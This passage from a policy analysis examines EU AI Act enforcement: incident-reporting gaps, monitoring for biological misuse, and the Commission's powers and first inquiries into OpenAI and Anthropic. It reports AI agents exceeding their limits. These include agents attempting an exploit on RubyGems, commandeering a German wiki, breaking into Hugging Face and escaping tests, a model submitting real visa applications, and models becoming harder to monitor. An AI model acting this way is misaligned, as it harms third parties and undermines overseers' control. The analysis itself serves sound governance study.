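Even for a model on the market, it can be hard to tell which incidents a provider must report. The Act's definition of a serious incident (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025) covers deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. The Code adds cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition does not mention.

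This gives a company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, more room to argue that it need not report an incident. If criminals used Meta's model to copy a bank's customer records, Meta might claim that the theft caused no serious harm to property. That argument is not very strong, because the theft could also breach rules that protect fundamental rights, such as privacy. A signatory would have five days to report the theft, although it could also point out that the Act's definitions take precedence over the Code's wording.

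Some incidents cause no obvious harm. Euractiv reported on 18 September 2026 that OpenAI had not submitted a report on an incident involving RubyGems, an online library of software. Independent researchers had found that OpenAI's agents targeted the library in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that the company could not confirm the attempted exploitation.

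In another case, OpenAI's agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. Euractiv reported that the company had not notified the AI Office of this either. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that it has, possibly after Euractiv's article came out. The Next Web also notes that nobody stole anything from the website, and that there is no obvious deadline for reporting misbehaviour that causes no concrete harm.

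*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a similar case in the United States. An Anthropic model was supposed to complete a practice version of a government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real one and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The government processed none of them, but Anthropic reported the episode anyway. It is hard to see which of the Code's deadlines would have applied to a comparable event in Europe.

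If companies had to file a formal report every time a model did something unexpected, the AI Office could receive thousands of trivial reports and overlook an important one. But near misses can reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt. At present, they can trigger an update to the Model Report only if the company thinks they materially undermine its risk assessment, and there is no fixed deadline for the update.

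GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, recommends making near-miss reporting mandatory and extending reporting to models in training, testing and internal use. These changes would cover most of the doubtful cases above. GovAI also notes that the EU does not require independent investigations, even of serious incidents, or routine sharing of lessons with the rest of the industry. OpenAI invited outside investigators to examine the Hugging Face incident, but another company could rely on an internal investigation alone.

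GovAI also recommends better ways to trace an AI agent to its developer, which would help with human misuse too. The model used in the October 2026 attack on the European Commission is not publicly known, and if its developer does not know either, no reporting deadline has started. To encourage early and candid reports, GovAI proposes trying out "safe harbor" arrangements that give companies some legal protection when they come forward. These could work well for near misses, but regulators would have to ensure that a company could not escape responsibility for poor safeguards just by reporting the result.

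### Biological misuse before anyone is ill

The incident deadlines are much less useful for biological weapons than for cyberattacks. The victim of a cyberattack may notice it, as Hugging Face did, but someone preparing a biological attack may have no victim until people fall ill. Before that, the provider mainly sees questions about biology, most of which could also come from students or researchers.

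After an outbreak, investigators might need months to establish that it was deliberate, and even longer to find out that a model had contributed. The ten-day deadline for reporting a death would begin only when the provider learned of its model's involvement. The report could still help investigators, but it would come too late to serve as a warning.

Useful warnings therefore have to come from events that caused no harm, such as blocked requests and suspended accounts. Examples include the five cases in which Anthropic blocked scientists' potentially dangerous research. None of the Code's deadlines clearly applies to such cases, because nobody died, fell ill or broke into a computer.

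A provider cannot simply report every suspicious conversation, because when attackers are very rare, most of the users it flags will be harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that a million people a month ask a model about biology, and ten of them want to cause harm. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would produce about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged users would be dangerous. People with biological expertise have to review the alarms, and they may need to look at an account's behaviour over weeks to distinguish a worrying project from a merely unusual one.

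In its October 2026 report on biological risk, GovAI found that outsiders know little about how providers monitor, escalate and respond to such findings. One of the report's five priorities is for providers to set up processes for all three, along with incident reporting designed for biological risk. Another is to link each capability threshold to a named response, so that a company does not have to improvise when a model crosses the threshold.

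For example, a provider could commit to having a biologist review the most serious alarms within a day, suspending the account during the review, and telling the AI Office about any credible attempt to develop a weapon, even if the safeguards stopped it. The Office might then notice similar attempts at several companies, a pattern no single provider could see.

Such a system would also bring some innocent scientists to the authorities' attention, and researchers who study dangerous diseases might avoid the best models for that reason. Providers could reduce the problem by leaving names out of reports to the AI Office unless a reviewer finds strong evidence of intent to cause harm. The Office needs to know what people are attempting and whether the safeguards work, and it can usually learn both without names.

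## What can EU authorities do, and what have they done?

The AI Office can respond to providers' reports by asking questions, running its own tests and, in an extreme case, ordering a model off the market. Only the European Commission, which includes the Office, has these powers over general-purpose models, and it has been able to use them since 2 August 2026. A national authority that is worried about a model can ask the Commission to act.

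### From a question to a recall

Article 91 of the AI Act allows the Commission to ask a provider for the documents it has to keep, such as its evaluation results, and for any other information needed to check compliance. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can send a second request if the first goes unanswered, and a company that ignores both risks a fine. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that a company also risks a fine if its answer is false, incomplete or misleading. This may be important because providers have so much freedom in estimating risk. A company can defend an optimistic estimate as a matter of judgement, but it would struggle to defend leaving out a test result that contradicted it.

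Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board. It can do this when a provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk at Union level. The Office can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to test it. If a provider reported that its safeguards remove 80% of the harm its model would add through ransomware, the Office could have specialists attack those safeguards to see whether the figure is believable.

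Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict its model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it. Withdrawing a model stops further supply, while a recall also reaches customers who already have it. The difference is small for a model on the provider's own servers, because the provider can switch it off for everyone. Neither order would do much about an open-weight model.

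The Commission can demand mitigation only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at Union level, so an alarming news report alone is not enough. The AI Act sets no such express condition for restricting or recalling a model, only the general one that the measure be necessary and appropriate. A court would presumably still expect strong evidence for the harsher measure.

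An order would often be unnecessary. Cornelißen notes that there is usually a structured dialogue first, where the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. For example, a company might promise to limit its model's strongest hacking abilities to vetted users. This would be quicker than a legal dispute, and the company would know in advance what it had agreed to.

Finally, Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies above a turnover of €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. The Commission can fine companies for breaking the Act's rules, refusing access to a model, disobeying an order, or giving incorrect or incomplete answers to its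 requests for information.

For a large company, a fine of 3% of yearly turnover equals about eleven days' sales, so restrictions on its model may deter it more. A company that made a fifth of its sales in the EU would lose about 5% of its yearly turnover if all those EU sales depended on a model it had to withdraw there for three months.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Commission can start an inquiry on its own initiative, but a scientific panel of independent experts can also formally prompt one. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for classification as having systemic risk. The alert must name a contact at the provider and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. After informing the AI Board, the Commission may use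 its powers to investigate, but it does not have to.

The second ground could be useful for biological risk. A small company might use far less computing than the Act's threshold to train a model that guides laboratory work as well as the best models do. The company may not think it has any systemic-risk duties. If panel members learned what the model could do, their alert could lead the Commission to designate it before anyone had misused it. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider if the panel needs it for its work.

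Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, met the panel in October. Its experts warned her that leading developers were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might go unreported. Euronews reported this in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises in detail. These warnings concerned the industry in general, whereas a qualified alert must concern a particular model.

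The Office can also get information from other sources. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other providers' models. An employee who knows that a company has hidden a failed biological evaluation could be a better source than formal requests, because the Office would otherwise not know what to ask for.

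### The first four months

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers take effect |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 7 September | The Commission confirms that OpenAI has filed an incident report about agents that used a German-language website as a message board |
| 10 September | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has access to Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra and is testing both |
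| 11 September | A Commission spokesperson mentions the possibility of recalling models |
| 9 October | A news agency reports that the Commission has demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 16 and 18 November | The AI Office reviews technological developments with the Act's Advisory Forum, and the Commission does so with the AI Board |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal investigations of both companies could open within weeks |

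According to Virkkunen's interview with Euractiv, published two days after the first requests went out, the Commission sent two sets of questions. One asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, and went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. The other was about safety and security. Virkkunen confirmed that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests, but she did not name them, and she said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them. Cornelißen's account, that the requests went to more than 30 providers, makes it sound as if the Commission had questioned most of the industry about safety.

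It is still unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the August recipients. The Commission said in September that it was in close contact with both, which would have been a reason to leave them out. But Constantin reports that Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, which would be an odd description of a group that included neither company. The Commission had certainly approached both by that date. *KI-Angriffe* (2026), from the German news agency dpa-AFX, reports that both companies had to provide information after several cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) carried a similar agency report three days later.

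The August questions on safety covered much of what determines whether someone can misuse a model. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. According to Constantin, the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. None of the reported questions is specific to biological weapons, though theft and poor monitoring would matter for that risk too.

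Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, saw the requests as the end of a very cooperative period. The AI Office now expected companies to have checked whether they were covered, prepared their documents, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler thought they were less simple than the title suggested. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55.

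The statement about recalls attracted more attention than the requests did. At the Commission's daily briefing on 11 September, a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents. Spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, and that it was high time for providers to get their advanced models under control. This was a warning, given in answer to a question about the Commission's legal powers, and Regnier did not announce action against any company. Cornelißen, who quotes the AFP news agency's report of the reply, calls it a threat.

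### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The October requests concerned two sets of events from the summer: the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and tests in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations without permission. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but according to Euronews, the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. This sequence fits the Act's design, in which binding requests follow if informal exchanges do not produce enough information.

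By late November, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor. A provider's case for releasing a model often depends on the provider's ability to detect misuse, so if monitoring has become harder, the Commission would have reason to doubt Model Reports that assume it still works.

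*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a December Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter said they expected formal proceedings that month or possibly in January. The Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Opening proceedings would show that the Commission thought it had a plausible case, but would not mean that either company had broken the law.

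These inquiries concern models that attacked outsiders during tests, without a criminal directing them. The results will still matter for misuse, because a model that can break out of a test environment and into another company's servers could do the same for an attacker. The questions about containment, monitoring and risk assessment would also be much the same if a criminal had stolen the model.

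### Work that looks beyond a single provider

Articles 91 to 93 let the Commission act on one provider at a time. They largely do not cover problems such as an attacker combining several companies' models or a hospital going a year without updating its software. Some of the EU's other work is meant to help with such problems.

The July 2026 Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence is the broadest attempt. The European Commission's factsheet describes it as a structured response to both the risks of advanced models and the opportunities they offer for security. The plan complements the AI Act by concentrating on the systems that attackers might target, whichever model they use. But it consists mostly of recommendations, as Euronews pointed out, so it would not require a water company that is slow to repair its systems to do so faster.

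ENISA's testing of Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra should be useful sooner. Staff who have worked with both models can judge which kinds of attack have become easy to carry out and warn national authorities. They can also compare the two models, which neither company can easily do because its rival's model is restricted. The testing is not an evaluation under Article 92, which is a task for the AI Office and can lead to an order, but ENISA's findings could give the Office a reason to start one.

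The European AI Office is also organising a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. The term generally means that outside evaluators work within a company, where they have access to unreleased models, internal records and the staff who run the tests. Testing a model through an API can reveal that a filter for dangerous biological content fails, but an embedded evaluator could also find out whether the company knew about the failure and released the model anyway. However, evaluators who spend months inside a company may come to depend on its goodwill, so the rules on their independence would have to be at least as strict as those for ordinary external evaluators.

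Another gap is within the Commission, which has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. As a result, one team supervises the service while the AI Office supervises the model. Lena-Maria Böswald of the policy group interface recommends, in a study summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), that the two teams connect their risk assessments and develop a shared risk matrix. This would help with misuse, for example if the team supervising ChatGPT noticed a new way round the model's safeguards that also affected every other product built on it.

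### Is enforcement too weak and too slow?

Days before the powers took effect, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. Two months later, according to Uuk, The New York Times reported that the AI safety unit had about 40. If 5 to 15 providers have systemic-risk duties, as the Code's drafters assumed, a staff of 36 would mean about two to seven people per provider. If ten providers each had one model that needed an updated report every six months, the unit would have 20 updates a year to read, as well as reports on new models and incidents, and would also have its own investigations to conduct.

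The Commission is making up for some of this with outside help. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and it will be able to use its contractors' evaluations and, from 2027, the further capacity it announced in July. But experienced officials, not contractors, have to decide whether a provider's reasons for accepting a risk are good enough. The Commission can also order mitigation only after an evaluation, so a shortage of evaluators would limit what it can demand in practice.

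Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and a party colleague of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, has complained that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods do not suit such a fast-moving technology. Regnier has answered such criticism by saying that the Act is fully enforced and no longer just "rules on paper". Virkkunen said in Dublin on 14 October that the AI Office had started enforcing the rules and that the Commission was ready to take all necessary steps.

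The Commission sent its first requests for information 22 days after the powers took effect, which is quick for a public authority using a new law. It also has good reason to gather documents before it accuses anyone, because a company could challenge a hasty decision in court. Yet four months after the powers took effect, its only known action towards OpenAI and Anthropic was to request information. Developers now replace their best models every few months, so a year-long inquiry could end with findings about a model that hardly anyone uses. A fine might still deter the company from repeating the mistake, but an order to fix the old model would achieve little.

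A deeper criticism is that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. The Future Society and two other civil-society groups make this argument in an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers such as Stuart Russell. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about training compute and evaluation results. They also urge the Commission to follow its requests with the full range of measures, up to fines and removal from the market. The first demand seems more important, because the Commission will have trouble justifying the harsher measures if it cannot tell whether a company's biological evaluation was any good.

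Dependence on American companies makes verification harder. ENISA was able to test Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, but the EU had to negotiate for access to Mythos, and a company can usually withdraw access it granted by agreement. The US government can also restrict access, and Cornelißen cites its June restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as an example of how quickly a model can become unavailable. The AI Office is in a stronger position than ENISA, because Article 92 lets it demand access and Article 101 lets the Commission fine a company that refuses. That right has not yet been tested in a dispute. If the US government forbade a company to share a model, the company would have to break US law, break EU law or leave the EU market.

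### Models in testing, in internal use and abroad

The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened during tests, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not cover such work. Scannell also called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes from a test as if the company had put it into service.

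A Commission official, speaking anonymously, gave Euronews a different reading. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Euronews noted that Hugging Face operates worldwide and that the incident affected customers in the EU.

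That comparison is a good argument for what the law should be. It is weaker as a reading of the current text, because the exemption depends on what the developer was doing and when, and does not mention the effects. Bloomberg's sources described another possible argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This avoids the need to show that an escape puts a model on the market, but it assumes the duty to assess risk applies during research, which Scannell denies. The Commission's case against OpenAI is easier than it appears from either argument, because one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale.

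The official's position also limits what the Commission can do in advance. In *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, Stan (2026) wrote that the Commission could evaluate models before release. But if the AI Office does not enforce the rules during testing, it would normally have to wait until an unreleased model had affected Europe. If criminals stole such a model and used it against a hospital, the official's reasoning would let the Commission act against the developer, but only after the attack. The August questions about containment suggest that the Office is at least trying to learn of weaknesses earlier.

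EU authorities have less power over models that a company offers only outside the EU, because the duties fall on providers that place a model on the EU market. Yet someone in another country can use an American or Chinese model to attack a power company in Austria. For the same reason, taking a model off the EU market could weaken cybersecurity, because attackers elsewhere would keep their access while the Austrian company's defenders would lose theirs. Ordering the provider to improve its safeguards would often be better, since a provider that builds a stronger filter for Europe can apply it everywhere. Withdrawal makes more sense for biological risk, where fewer people need the dangerous abilities for defence, though it would not stop an attacker abroad either.

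The Commission is responding to this problem through diplomacy. Virkkunen has raised international rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, arguing that incidents like the one at Hugging Face often cross borders and are likely to happen again. Finland and Norway are leading a proposal for an international organisation to watch over AI safety. Another 20 countries have signed it, and the EU supports it too, according to Uuk. The open letter asks the EU to also back a Canadian proposal for a Technology Stability Board. The US government has opposed international regulation because it fears the effect on innovation. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, von der Leyen saw a new opportunity to discuss global rules with American legislators, but expected it to take time.
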